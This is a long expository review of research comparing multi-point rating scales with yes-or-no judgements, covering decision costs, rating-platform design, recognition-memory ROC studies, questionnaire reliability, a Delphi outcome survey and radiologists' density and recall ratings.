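| Scale | Best cut available | Expected cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | none, so reject everything | 0.500 |
| 3 points | 0.67 | 0.444 |
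| 4 points | 0.75 | 0.406 |
| 5 points | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| 7 points | 0.86 | 0.408 |
| Direct question set at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.400 |

Seven points do slightly worse than four here because none of their boundaries is as close to 0.8. A direct question set at 0.8 leads to better decisions than seven equal bins, even though, for evenly spread outputs, it keeps only 48% of the variance and the bins keep 98%.

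The direct question no longer has this advantage when the losses from the two mistakes change. If each mistake now carries a loss of 1, the threshold for accepting an output moves from 0.8 to 0.5. The team can't use verdicts collected at 0.8 to distinguish an output with p = 0.7 from one with p = 0.1, so it must keep rejecting both, at an expected loss of 0.34 per output. With five-point ratings, it can move its cut to 0.4 or 0.6 and reduce the expected loss to 0.26. The two-point scale, which was useless before, now achieves the minimum of 0.25. Extra points are therefore worth having when a team will reuse its ratings for decisions with different losses.

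Few rating scales ask for probabilities. If the categories have labels such as "good" and "very good", the team can't tell from the labels whether any boundary falls at 0.8. It would have to check a sample of outputs in each category and accept only the categories in which more than 80% are good.

### Simulations in which fewer options win

The claim that a shorter scale can be more accurate also appears in research on ratings in general. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, simulated items with true scores from 0 to 99, converted the scores to scales with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 options, and rescaled the averages to the original range. They measured how far each result was from the true average. In their first model, which assigned random frequencies to the 100 possible scores, ten options came closest for 53% of items, five for 17% and two for almost 6%.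 When they compared only the two-option and three-option scales, the two-option scale came closer 37% of the time.

In one of their examples, a three-option scale gives a larger error than a two-option scale. Half of an item's scores are near 30 and half are near 60, so the true average is 45. On the two-option scale, with a boundary at 50, half the scores become 0 and half become 1. Their average of 0.5 converts back to 50, an error of 5. On the three-option scale, the scores near 30 become 0 and those near 60 become 1, but the maximum is now 2, so the same average converts back to only 25, an error of 20.

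Both scales separate the two groups of scores perfectly, so the third option loses no information. The error comes from the numbers assigned to the categories. Stretching the average back assumes equally spaced points, as the standard rescaling formula does. There would be no error if each category were assigned the average of the scores in it.

Ganzfried and Yusuf's most striking result has the same explanation. They also limited the ten-option ratings, numbered 0 to 9, to the range from 3 to 7, because reviewers may avoid the ends of a scale. Two-option ratings then came closer to the true average than ten-option ratings for 93% of items. This limit cuts off three options at the bottom and only two at the top, which raises the average by about 3.3 points on the 100-point range when the scores are spread evenly. When the limit was 3 to 6, which cuts off three at each end, two-option ratings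 were closer only 32% of the time.

With real ratings, more options generally reduced the error. For the overall scores of 1,842 hotels on TripAdvisor, originally on a five-point scale, the average error fell from 1.04 with two options to 0.15 with four. None of these results applies directly to accepting or rejecting, because the simulations measured errors in an average. An average can be wrong by 20 points without changing any verdict, or nearly right when several outputs have been wrongly accepted or rejected.

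### Choosing one question for everyone

Rating scales on online platforms often have a boundary in the wrong place. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems*, cite a finding that 75% of Airbnb reviews give the maximum of five stars. This heavy use of the top of a scale is called rating inflation. If quality were normally distributed and 75% of items received five stars, the scale would keep at most 60% of the variance in quality, however finely the other four points divided the remaining quarter of items. A yes-or-no question that split the items in half would keep 64%. Yes-or-no ratings can be inflated too. Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, cite figures showing that the average eBay seller has 99.3% positive ratings and the median seller has 100%.

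Garg and Johari asked which yes-or-no question would let a platform rank its items most quickly. They describe each question by a curve, β(θ), the chance that an item of quality θ gets a yes. For a strict question, such as whether an experience was the best the customer has ever had, the curve stays near 0 for most items. The platform ranks items by their share of yeses. Any curve that rises steadily with quality will eventually produce the right order, so Garg and Johari looked for the one that needs the fewest ratings.

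The best curve puts acceptance rates further apart near one half, where they vary most from sample to sample. In one of Garg and Johari's examples, the best of three items gets a yes half the time and the worst gets one 10% of the time. The middle item should get a yes about 28% of the time, slightly below the midpoint of 30%. For five levels of quality with equal numbers of ratings, solving their equations gives acceptance rates of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 1, with gaps of 0.35 in the middle and 0.15 at the ends.

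The purpose of the ranking also matters. If a platform mainly wants to identify its worst sellers, sellers in the top half should get a yes at least 80% of the time, which leaves most of the range for separating the bottom half. By this reasoning, inflated ratings are acceptable for catching the worst items, or when good items receive many more ratings than poor ones. Garg and Johari consider them clearly suboptimal in other cases.

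To test the method, Garg and Johari recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge ten English paragraphs that experts had already scored. Workers described each paragraph by choosing one of six adjectives, ranging from "abysmal" to "phenomenal". Garg and Johari used these choices to estimate how often people would say yes if asked whether each paragraph was, for example, "good" or better. They then searched for the mix of such questions, shown to users at random, that came closest to the ideal curve. In simulated markets with 500 items, this mix produced better rankings than an equal mix of all the questions, but worse ones than the ideal curve. Showing every user the same question is a special case of this design.

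Garg and Johari inferred yes-or-no answers from the adjectives workers chose, rather than asking for them directly. They counted "good" and every adjective above it as a yes to "good or better". If people are more lenient when asked the yes-or-no question itself, the platform will get a different curve from the one it planned.

### Different questions for different raters

A single question works badly for ranking if people agree too closely. When everyone uses exactly the same threshold, every user gives an item the same answer, and the platform can sort its items into only two groups. A gradual curve avoids this because users disagree about the items in the middle. Shan and colleagues propose giving different users different questions instead.

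In their model, each item receives k yes-or-no ratings, and its score is the number of yeses. They judge a ranking by taking two items at random and counting 1 if they are in the right order, −1 if they are in the wrong order and 0 if they tie. A perfect ranking averages 1. Since the number of yeses can only be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k, the platform can distinguish at most k + 1 groups. If the groups are in the right order, ties are the only loss. The chance that two random items tie is the sum of the squared group sizes, which is smallest when the groups are equal, and it is then 1/(k + 1). The best possible ranking score is therefore

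1 − 1/(k + 1)

Yes-or-no questions rank items best when their thresholds are evenly spaced. An item's quality here is the share of items it beats, so the thresholds for four raters are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An item at 0.7 gets three yeses and a no. A five-point rating is made up of the same four answers, but here each comes from a different person. The ranking score is 0.8 with four raters and 0.909 with ten. Shan and colleagues estimate that the best single question would score about 0.785 with ten ratings, and they prove that none could score more than 0.853.

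The platform can do better still if each question depends on the earlier answers. The first user says whether the item is above 0.5. After a yes, the next question has a threshold of 0.75, and after a no it has a threshold of 0.25. Each answer halves the range in which the item can lie, so k answers sort the items into 2^k equal groups and the ranking score is

1 − 1/2^k

Three ratings score 0.875 this way, compared with 0.75 for three fixed questions, and it would take seven fixed questions to match them. The platform also has to rank items by the order of their answers. "Yes, no" places an item between 0.5 and 0.75, while "no, yes" places it between 0.25 and 0.5, though each has one yes. Shan and colleagues prove that adapting the questions brings no gain over the best fixed ones if the platform only counts yeses. Collecting ratings in batches gives an intermediate score, which is 1 − 1/36,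 or 0.972, for ten ratings in two batches of five.

Both formulas assume that every user answers without error, even for items just above or below a threshold. They also assume that the platform can word a question to match any threshold, that quality has a single dimension, and that every pair of items matters equally. Shan and colleagues describe the optimal designs as principles rather than literal targets, and leave open how quickly the gains shrink as answers become noisier.

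A simple calculation suggests that noise matters most for the adaptive design. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, three adaptive ratings score about 0.70 and three fixed ones about 0.60, so adapting still helps. But a wrong answer to the first question puts an item in the wrong half of the scale, and later questions can't correct the error. The adaptive score therefore stays below 0.80 however many questions are added. Fixed questions with evenly spaced thresholds keep improving and overtake the adaptive ones at around 15 ratings.

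Shan and colleagues also prove a result that allows for noise. If the chance of a yes rises gradually with an item's quality, a platform can always improve on a single question by asking half the users a lenient version and the other half a strict one. For example, an item with a 0.3 chance of a yes on the original question would have a 0.6 chance on the lenient one and no chance on the strict one. Two users, one per question, would still give it 0.6 yeses on average, but the variance would fall from 0.42 to 0.24. This requires the chance of a yes to rise twice as steeply on the lenient question as on the original. Rewording a question may make people stricter or more lenient without making them better at telling items apart, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

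Spreading out the thresholds makes sense for a platform that wants to rank everything, but a team with a single threshold to enforce is better off asking several raters the same question. If each rater independently has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether an output meets the threshold, a majority of five will be right about 99% of the time.

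## Experiments in which people rate and also answer yes or no

The advantages of extra scale points described in the previous section depend on people judging as consistently on a long scale as on a short one. Psychologists have tested this mostly in experiments on memory and perception, where the experimenter knows the right answer. In a typical recognition test, people study a list of words and then see those words mixed with new ones. They either say whether each word is old or new, or rate how sure they are that it is old.

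### Two ways to draw the same curve

Ratings can produce an ROC curve with fewer experiments than yes-or-no answers. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* gives the example of people who taste food to detect rancidity. After a taster says whether a sample is rancid, the experimenter asks whether the taster is sure, thinks so or is only guessing. The six possible ratings give five points on the curve in a single session, which would otherwise take five separate yes-or-no experiments.

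The shortcut works only if ratings and yes-or-no answers lie on the same curve. Early work on perception, including a 1959 experiment by Egan, Schulman and Greenberg, suggested that they do, and ratings became the usual method.

Memory researchers still disagree about this. Signal detection theory predicts a curved ROC from both tasks. A rival model holds that people either detect what a word is or guess. They detect an old word with probability D_o and a new word with probability D_n, and otherwise guess "old" with probability g:

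hit rate = D_o + (1 − D_o)g

false-alarm rate = (1 − D_n)g

If an experimenter makes people guess "old" more often, for example by raising the reward for hits, both rates rise linearly with g, so the points lie on a straight line. Points from the same people's ratings can lie on a bent line, even if the model is correct. In the table, people detect half the old words and half the new ones. When rating, they guess "old" half the time, always call a guess "unsure", and call a detected word "sure" 80% of the time.

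| Criterion | Ratings: hit rate | Ratings: false-alarm rate | Yes-or-no: hit rate | Yes-or-no: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (only "sure old" counts; never guess "old") | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Middle ("unsure old" also counts; guess "old" half the time) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lenient (all but "sure new" count; always guess "old") | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Ratings and yes-or-no answers match only at the middle cut. The strict cut counts only top-category ratings as yes, so it leaves out a fifth of the words that people detected. A curved ROC from ratings therefore can't rule out the detect-or-guess model, and researchers need yes-or-no data to test it.

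Bröder and Schütz (2009) reanalysed yes-or-no data from 59 experiments and concluded that both models remained plausible. They then ran three experiments that varied the share of old words in the test in five steps from 10% to 90%, and the ROCs were straight. Dube and Rotello (2012) objected that most of the reanalysed ROCs had only two points, which cannot show whether a line is straight or curved. Without those ROCs, the data favoured signal detection. In two new experiments, they changed what they told people about the share of old words. Each condition in the second experiment had 77 old and 77 new words. Most of the ROCs from the two experiments were curved, both for the group and for individuals.

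Signal detection's better fit did not settle the dispute, because the version Dube and Rotello used can fit a wider range of data, including random error. When analysts penalise the models for this flexibility, yes-or-no data from individual participants favour the detect-or-guess model overall. The two models give the same account of the boundary between "old" and "new" when someone derives verdicts from ratings, but they differ on the other cuts along the scale. In signal detection, those cuts are stricter or more lenient versions of the same judgement, whereas in the detect-or-guess model they also depend on how readily a person says "sure".

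### A moved criterion that looked like poorer judgement

Confidence ratings can reveal a cut-point shift that acceptance rates obscure. When people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises, they are influenced by whether they already believe it. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes experiments by Dube and colleagues that also collected confidence ratings. Points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on a single curve, so believability had changed people's willingness to accept a conclusion but not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Earlier analyses had concluded that believability does affect that ability.

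The earlier table of one rater's hit and false-alarm rates shows how the mistake can arise. The gap between the two rates is 44 percentage points at a cut of 4 but 30 at a cut of 5. Someone who compared only these gaps would think the rater had become less accurate, although only the cut had changed.

ROC experiments can therefore show whether a change of criterion is enough to explain a change in hit and false-alarm rates. They cannot rule out order reversals, which show up only when the same person gives both kinds of judgement on each item. *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study* (2008) did this with nine experienced radiologists and 155 breast-screening examinations. The radiologists decided whether to recall each woman for further procedures and also rated the examination on a nearly continuous scale. The study compared the recall decisions with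 the radiologists' ROC curves, but such data also allow a direct search for reversals.

### Whether longer scales make boundaries less steady

The models in the earlier sections keep each rater's thresholds fixed, but the thresholds may move from one judgement to the next. Psychologists call this criterion noise. Aaron Benjamin and colleagues argued that a longer scale should increase this noise because people have more thresholds to keep in mind.

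Benjamin, Tullis and Lee (2013) tested the idea by giving different groups two, four or eight options for judging whether they had studied a word. The longer scales ran from "sure no" to "sure yes". Groups with more options appeared to have poorer memories, as the idea predicts.

A formula shows how much damage criterion noise can do. Let d be the distance between the average old word and the average new word, measured in standard deviations of the impressions they produce. If the thresholds also vary, with standard deviation c in the same units, the effective distance is

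d / √(1 + c²)

When d = 2 and the threshold is halfway between the averages, people with steady thresholds are right 84% of the time. This falls to 81% when c = 0.5 and 76% when c = 1. Moving the cut does not remove the errors, because they have no consistent direction. They can look like order reversals in a single set of ratings, but they largely cancel out over repeated judgements.

The size of criterion noise is disputed. In an earlier experiment, Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009) had people judge sets of one, two or four words. Random variation between words should partly average out in larger sets, while noise in the criterion should not. They concluded that criterion noise matters. Malmberg and Xu drew a similar conclusion from work with a four-point scale in *The influence of averaging and noisy decision strategies on the recognition memory*.

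Kellen, Klauer and Singmann reanalysed the word-set data, added their own experiment and questioned whether criterion noise contributes much. Benjamin (2013), in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?*, challenged some of their conclusions and raised problems with their new data. Kellen and his colleagues replied with further analyses in *On the Measurement of Criterion Noise in Signal Detection Theory* (2013). The experiment with two, four and eight options is more relevant to choosing a scale than the word sets are, because it varied the length of the scale. But each person used only one scale, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's ratings contradicted the verdicts that person would have given.

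More categories can still help when criterion noise is substantial. In the previous section's example, where half the variance in a rater's impressions was noise, five points captured 46% of the variance in quality and two captured 32%. Suppose that the boundaries on the five-point scale move together and the single boundary between accept and reject is steady. The five-point scale would fall to 32% only if its moving boundaries added 0.89 times as much variance as the rater's existing noise. But converting five-point ratings to accept or reject loses the benefit of the extra categories without removing the extra noise, so a team making a single decision with a known standard has a reason to ask the yes-or-no question directly.

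### What confidence adds to an answer already given

In many memory experiments, people make a yes-or-no judgement first and give a rating afterwards. Weidemann and Kahana (2016), in *Assessing recognition memory using confidence ratings and response times*, analysed 3,120 sessions from 171 young adults. In each session, participants studied lists of words and tried to recall them, then took a recognition test. They said aloud whether each word was old or new and rated their confidence in that answer from 1, "very unsure", to 5, "very sure".

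To find out what the ratings added, Weidemann and Kahana needed to know how well the verdicts did alone. They imagined replacing each confidence rating with the throw of a die. This leaves an ROC made of two straight lines that meet at the point for the verdicts, and the area under it is

(1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

The yes-or-no answers alone gave an area of 0.87, so hit rates exceeded false-alarm rates by about 74 percentage points. Weidemann and Kahana also tested whether response time could replace a confidence rating, assuming that quicker answers rest on stronger evidence. The table shows areas calculated from the gains their paper reports, for words that participants had recalled earlier in the session and for words they had not.

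| Old words | Verdict alone | Verdict and response time | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled earlier | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.960 |
| Not recalled earlier | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.889 |

Confidence ratings closed 61% of the gap between the verdicts' score and a perfect score for recalled words, and 35% for other words. Response times gave a little over a third of that gain and required no extra questions. They are less dependable, because a quick answer may be a guess. In some sessions, quick answers were less accurate than slow ones.

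Confidence separated correct from incorrect "old" answers much better than it separated correct from incorrect "new" ones. If the same holds for judgements of quality, a follow-up rating would help a team tighten its standard by dropping the least certain acceptances. It would help less with relaxing the standard, because the team would have to choose among rejected outputs. Weidemann and Kahana could not tell whether people are worse at rating their confidence in "new" answers or whether the evidence for those answers varies less.

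This design can't reveal a cut-point shift or an order reversal. Participants gave a verdict and then rated their confidence in it, so the scale that combines the two places every "old" answer above every "new" one and is bound to agree with the verdicts.

Asking for the verdict first may also protect people from the effects of a long scale. When people say "old" or "new" and then rate their confidence on 4, 5, 20 or 100 points, accuracy rises with confidence in much the same way on every scale. This is compatible with the results of Benjamin, Tullis and Lee, whose participants made the whole judgement on the rating scale.

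### Averages can agree when single verdicts do not

Unlike recognition tests, judgements of quality often have no right answers. Linguists face this problem when they ask native speakers whether a sentence sounds acceptable. They collect yes-or-no answers, ratings on a Likert scale (usually with five or seven points), or finer judgements. In magnitude estimation, for example, speakers give each sentence a number in proportion to how acceptable it sounds compared with a reference sentence. To compare these methods, linguists usually average each sentence's scores over many speakers, then correlate the averages from one method with those from another.

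A high correlation between averages can coexist with very poor agreement between single judgements. Suppose both tasks measure the same underlying acceptability, with fresh noise for each judgement. Let v be the variance of that noise divided by the variance between sentences, and let n be the number of people who judge each sentence in each task. Leaving aside the rounding of impressions into categories, the correlation between the averages is

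r = 1 / (1 + v/n)

The table gives results for v = 2, meaning a single judgement contains twice as much noise as information about the sentence. The last column assumes normal distributions and a cut at the median in both tasks.

| People per task | Correlation between averages | Sentences with the same verdict in both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 81% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 91% |

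With 50 people, ratings and yes-or-no verdicts seem almost interchangeable, although one person's rating and verdict agree only 61% of the time. Random noise causes all the disagreement in this example. A linguist comparing average acceptability can use either method, but a team with one rating per output can't assume that the verdicts it derives from those ratings are equally sound.

Averages can also hide systematic reversals between ratings and yes-or-no answers. For example, ten speakers might judge sentences X and Y. Five rate X higher but accept only Y, and the other five rate Y higher but accept only X. If all ten use the same two ratings, X and Y have the same average rating and the same acceptance rate, so the averages are consistent even though every speaker accepts only the sentence they rate lower.

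The choice of sentences also affects the correlation. Linguists often include clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable sentences, which even very different methods will tell apart. If half the sentences belong to each group, and the groups' averages are four within-group standard deviations apart on both methods, the methods will correlate at 0.8 even if their scores within each group are completely unrelated. The borderline sentences, which matter most for placing a cut between accept and reject, contribute little to the correlation.

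A correlation also doesn't show whether the cut between accepting and rejecting has moved. If speakers become more lenient when they have only two options, the correlation may stay high while acceptance rates rise. Researchers can detect this by comparing the acceptance rate with the share of ratings above a chosen cut. They can also find sentences whose average order reverses between the tasks, even if different people do each one. To find reversals within individuals, they need the same speakers to do both tasks.

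### Reliability and the number of options

Research on questionnaires offers far more data about scale length, but it mainly measures reliability rather than agreement with a verdict. Reliability is the share of variance in scores that comes from stable differences between people rather than random error.

*How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) describes two conflicting sets of results on how the number of options affects a scale's reliability. In several older studies, reliability rose as the number of options increased from two to seven and then levelled off. Preston and Colman (2000) found that seven to ten options gave the best balance between reliability and ease of use, and that reliability was lower with fewer than five or more than ten. Other researchers found gains on much longer scales. Champney and Marshall, for example, reported marked improvement up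 to 12 options, smaller gains up to 30 and a slight decline after that.

Yang and colleagues suspected that statistical methods caused some of this conflict. Researchers had often divided continuous answers into categories before analysing them, which loses some of the detail. Yang's team instead used a model that handles continuous answers directly. They compared ten formats in a career-interest assessment of 3,434 junior high school students, ranging from five points to a line on which students could mark any position.

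Reliability generally rose with the number of options, though not at every step. Gains slowed at about seven or eight options, but the 101-point scale and the continuous line had the highest estimates. The results suggest that long scales don't necessarily overwhelm respondents. They don't show how many points are needed to capture an accept-or-reject judgement, because none of the formats offered a yes-or-no choice.

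Yang and colleagues also cite a simulation by MacCallum and colleagues in which cutting continuous data in two reduced reliability from 0.80 to 0.50. As calculated in the previous section, a median cut keeps 64% of the variance, which would reduce a reliability of 0.80 to almost the same value, 0.51.

Reliability limits how well derived verdicts can agree, but less strictly than its usual values may suggest. If two sets of normally distributed scores correlate at r and both have a cut at the median, the share of items with the same verdict is

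1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. At a reliability of 0.80, verdicts derived from two equivalent sets of scores agree 80% of the time, and at 0.90 they agree 86% of the time. Ten points of reliability therefore buy about six points of agreement. The formula assumes that the cut stays in the same place. If everyone is stricter when answering a yes-or-no question, agreement between ratings and verdicts falls while the reliability of both may stay the same.

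A summary figure for a whole scale can also obscure losses at the levels that matter most. Van Bebber, Wigman and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, studied a Dutch questionnaire that asks how often people have had symptoms of psychological distress. Its five answer options range from "no" to "very often or constantly", but its users usually merge the top three before adding the scores.

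Merging answers lowered the scale's correlations with related measures by less than 0.02. However, it raised the standard error of the estimates by 0.10 to 0.25 for people with medium or high distress, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1. A clinic looking for its most distressed patients would therefore have less precise estimates for them. Van Bebber and colleagues merged existing answers and did not ask a question with fewer options, so their study measures the information lost but can't show a shift or a reversal between two kinds of judgement.

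### Response styles that resemble reversals

Some people use a rating scale in ways that have little to do with what they are judging. For example, people with an extreme response style prefer the ends of the scale, while others avoid them. Kutscher and Eid (2024), in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, asked whether people would use a scale better if they chose it themselves. In their study, 7,042 online workers completed an eight-item well-being questionnaire twice, once on an assigned scale with 4, 6 or 11 points and once on whichever of these scales they preferred.

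When people chose their own scales, 55–58% used the categories in the ordinary way, with each category being the most likely answer at some level of well-being. That was 12–15 percentage points more than with assigned scales. More than 40% still did not, so a suitable scale solves only part of the problem. Kutscher and Eid also cite evidence that longer scales are more likely to produce disordered categories, which don't follow the expected order along the underlying trait.

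Differences in raters' response styles can make shifts in the cut-point look like order reversals. Suppose rater M gives high ratings freely and accepts only outputs rated 5, while rater N gives high ratings sparingly and accepts anything rated 3 or higher. M rejects 4s and N accepts 3s, so no single cut fits the pooled data, yet each rater's verdicts fit a cut on that rater's own ratings. Researchers should therefore look for a separate cut for each rater before concluding that ratings and verdicts disagree about the order. If raters choose their own scales, researchers also need a separate cut for each scale.

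Kutscher and Eid left the middle category out of their two shorter scales because people often misuse it to avoid answering. According to the studies they review, scales with an even number of points are about as reliable and valid as scales with an odd number. However, van Bebber and colleagues report that a review by Cox recommended an odd number of points wherever a neutral position makes sense. A neutral option may be worth having when measuring opinions because some people really are neutral, even though it makes verdicts derived from the ratings harder to interpret.

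### The case for forcing a choice

Sara Dolnicar and colleagues have argued that many surveys should use forced binary questions, which offer only two answers. Such questions are quick and simple, and they leave no room for a preference for the middle or the ends of a scale. Van Bebber and colleagues summarise several results that support this view. Peabody found that people who often chose the most positive answer also tended to choose the most negative one, which suggests that scores partly reflect response style. Hilbert and colleagues compared yes-or-no answers, a five-point scale and a continuous line. The scale and the line produced dimensions in people's answers that the questionnaire was not designed to measure.

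An extra dimension that affects ratings but not yes-or-no answers could cause real order reversals between the two. For example, two people with the same view might give different ratings because one prefers strong answers. The extra dimensions are only indirect evidence of such reversals, because they describe patterns across many answers.

The main objection to forced binary questions is that they record too little information, which is why Cox considered scales with only two or three options inadequate. In an experiment with two, three and five options, Maydeu-Olivares and colleagues found that reliability rose with the number of options, although correlations with related measures did not improve and the statistical model fitted less well. Forced choices also don't remove one response style, the tendency to agree with any statement, because people can agree just as easily by answering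 yes. Researchers usually counter this by wording half the statements in the opposite direction.

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of questions behind each score. Jacoby and Matell found that merging options into two or three categories had little effect on a scale's reliability, but questionnaires usually add up many answers. If a single yes-or-no answer has a reliability of 0.30 and a single five-point answer has 0.40, the standard formula for combining equivalent questions gives 0.87 and 0.91 for totals of 16 answers, so the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.04. A team that judges each output once has no such total to rely on, so questionnaire studies are likely to understate how much reliability it would lose by collecting only yes-or-no answers.

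## Ratings that settle real decisions

In most of the studies described so far, the answers had no consequences outside the study. But people also use ratings to decide practical matters, such as which women need more tests after a mammogram and which papers a conference publishes. These decisions show what a cut does in practice, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because the rater often doesn't make the final decision.

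### Two scales in one survey

Clinical trials of the same condition often measure different things, which makes their results hard to combine. Researchers therefore try to agree on a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that every trial should report. They usually start with a Delphi survey, in which people rate a long list of candidate outcomes over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each. Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021), in *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, used such a survey on pelvic girdle pain to compare a five-point scale with a nine-point one. They used a web link to assign each of 205 participants at random to one scale for all three rounds.

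A rating of at least 4 on the short scale, or at least 7 on the long one, counted as "important". An outcome passed if at least 70% of the members of three groups, including patients, gave it such a rating. The other groups were clinicians, researchers, people who were both, and service providers or policymakers. Every outcome went on to the second round, along with new ones suggested by participants, but only those that passed the second round went on to the third.

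| | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in round 1 | 41 of 53 | 29 of 53 |
| Passed in round 2 | 37 of 68 | 20 of 68 |
| Passed in round 3 | 24 of 37 | 11 of 20 |
| Passed, out of the five outcomes finally chosen | 5 | 4 |

The short scale therefore produced a list more than twice as long. Most of the gap arose before the last round, in which the pass rates of 65% and 55% did not differ significantly (Z = 0.73).

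Respondents to the two surveys largely agreed about which outcomes mattered most. In the first round, before anyone had seen other people's answers, all 29 outcomes that passed on the nine-point scale also passed on the five-point scale, along with 12 more. Ten of the 11 outcomes on the final nine-point list were also on the five-point list. A shift in the cut-point would produce this pattern. If the scales had led people to value different things, several outcomes should have passed on each scale but failed on the other.

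Much of the shift probably comes from where the rule set the cut-off. The middle point on both scales was for people who were unsure whether an outcome was important. On the five-point scale, the next point up was 4, so even a slight lean towards "important" counted in the outcome's favour. On the nine-point scale, the same person could choose 6, which did not count. The standard rescaling formula does not show this difference, because it converts both a 4 out of 5 and a 7 out of 9 to 0.75. But if the points divide a line into equal stretches, the ratings that count cover the top 40% of the five-point scale and only the top third of the nine-point scale. One test of this explanation would be to count a 6 as "important" and see how many more outcomes pass.

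The 70% requirement can also turn a small difference between raters into a large difference between lists. Suppose each of 20 patients has a 75% chance of rating an outcome as important on one scale and a 65% chance on the other. The chance that at least 14 of them do so is 79% on the first scale and 42% on the second.

Some groups were so small that one person could decide the result. In the second round, 90% of clinicians and 83% of patients using the nine-point scale rated emotional symptoms as important, compared with 74% and 79% of those using the five-point scale. Yet emotional symptoms passed only on the five-point scale. On the nine-point scale, only nine of the 14 clinician-researchers rated them 7 or higher, and one more such rating would have been enough for them to pass. Sexual functioning failed in the same round because only five of the 12 patients supported it, even though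 three professional groups did.

Eleven people then met to choose the final set from the two lists combined, and they kept five outcomes. All five had passed on the short scale and four on the long one. Remus and colleagues count this in favour of the short scale, but caution that it is only one study. However, the short scale passed 24 outcomes and the long scale 11, so the short scale's list was more likely to contain any given outcome. It also included 19 outcomes that the meeting discarded, compared with seven on the long scale's list. Which scale did better depends on whether it is worse to lose a good candidate or to spend time discussing a poor one.

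Longer scales are not always stricter. Remus and colleagues cite an earlier survey by De Meyer and colleagues in which almost twice as many outcomes counted as important on a nine-point scale as on a three-point one. That survey defined consensus differently, so the two results may reflect the definitions of consensus as much as the scales.

### Breast density read twice

Radiologists grade how much dense tissue a mammogram shows, because dense tissue can hide a cancer and raises the risk of one. The BI-RADS scale has four grades, from fatty to extremely dense, and researchers often group the upper two as high density. To measure consistency, van der Waal, den Heeten and colleagues had three radiologists grade 250 mammograms twice (*Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software*, 2015).

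| Radiologist | Same grade both times | Same half of the scale both times | Changes of grade | Changes that crossed the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% | 88.4% | 54 | 29 |
| 2 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 38 | 11 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 86.4% | 93 | 34 |

On average, the radiologists repeated their exact grade 75.3% of the time and stayed in the same half of the scale 90.1% of the time. This gain comes entirely from merging the four grades into two halves, because both figures use the same grades and nobody answered a yes-or-no question. All but one of the 185 changes were between neighbouring grades. If these changes had been spread evenly across the scale's three boundaries, a third would have crossed the middle one. In fact 40% did, and the other 60% no longer counted as changes after merging. To be more consistent than the merged grades, answers to a direct question about high density would therefore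 have to be repeated more than 90.1% of the time, not 75.3%.

Merging a scale's grades into two categories can raise agreement even after correcting for chance. *Evaluation of mammographic density patterns* compares two readings of 375 images. Merging the BI-RADS grades into two categories raised kappa from 0.76 to 0.82, and doing the same with Boyd's density scale raised it from 0.68 to 0.82.

Where the cutoff falls matters more when different radiologists grade the same women. In van der Waal and colleagues' study, the three radiologists each placed between 38% and 45% of 992 women in the top two density grades, but between 5.5% and 17.9% in the top grade alone. If only women with extremely dense breasts were eligible for an extra scan, one radiologist would offer it to more than three times as many women as another.

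### Suspicion ratings and the decision to recall

In *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study*, the comparison of nine radiologists from the previous section, the point representing a radiologist's recall decisions lay on average 0.016 from that radiologist's ROC curve (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.063). Neither format was clearly more accurate. This average does not show whether the radiologists would rank in the same order under both formats. It could be close to zero because each radiologist did equally well in both, or because some did better with ratings and others with decisions, which might change their order.

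*Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) reports individual results for five radiologists who read 200 cases, 20 of which showed cancer. They chose which cases to recall and scored their confidence in each lesion they marked. The areas under their ROC curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Their recall decisions alone, treated as a two-line ROC curve as in the previous section, give areas from 0.78 to 0.85. One radiologist ranks first on both measures and another ranks last on both, with the other three almost level. But the radiologists gave confidence scores only to cases they had recalled, so the two rankings could not have differed much.

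A scale with many levels may add little to a yes-or-no judgement when radiologists are sure of what they see. According to *Binary and non binary detection tasks*, a radiologist who sees an abnormality typically reports confidence above 89%, and one who does not see it reports confidence below 11%. If all ratings fell in those two ranges, any threshold between 11% and 89% would give the same yes-or-no judgements.

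Ratings from real screening were more spread out. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which 21 Dutch radiologists rated mammograms during their normal work. They swiped across a coloured bar on a tablet that was labelled from "normal" to "malignant". The scores covered the whole range, though the radiologists had been told to use all of it. They were also told to swipe to the right of centre if they recalled the woman and to the left if they did not. A cut at the centre should therefore match their decisions, so the trial can't be used to detect a cut-point shift or an order reversal.

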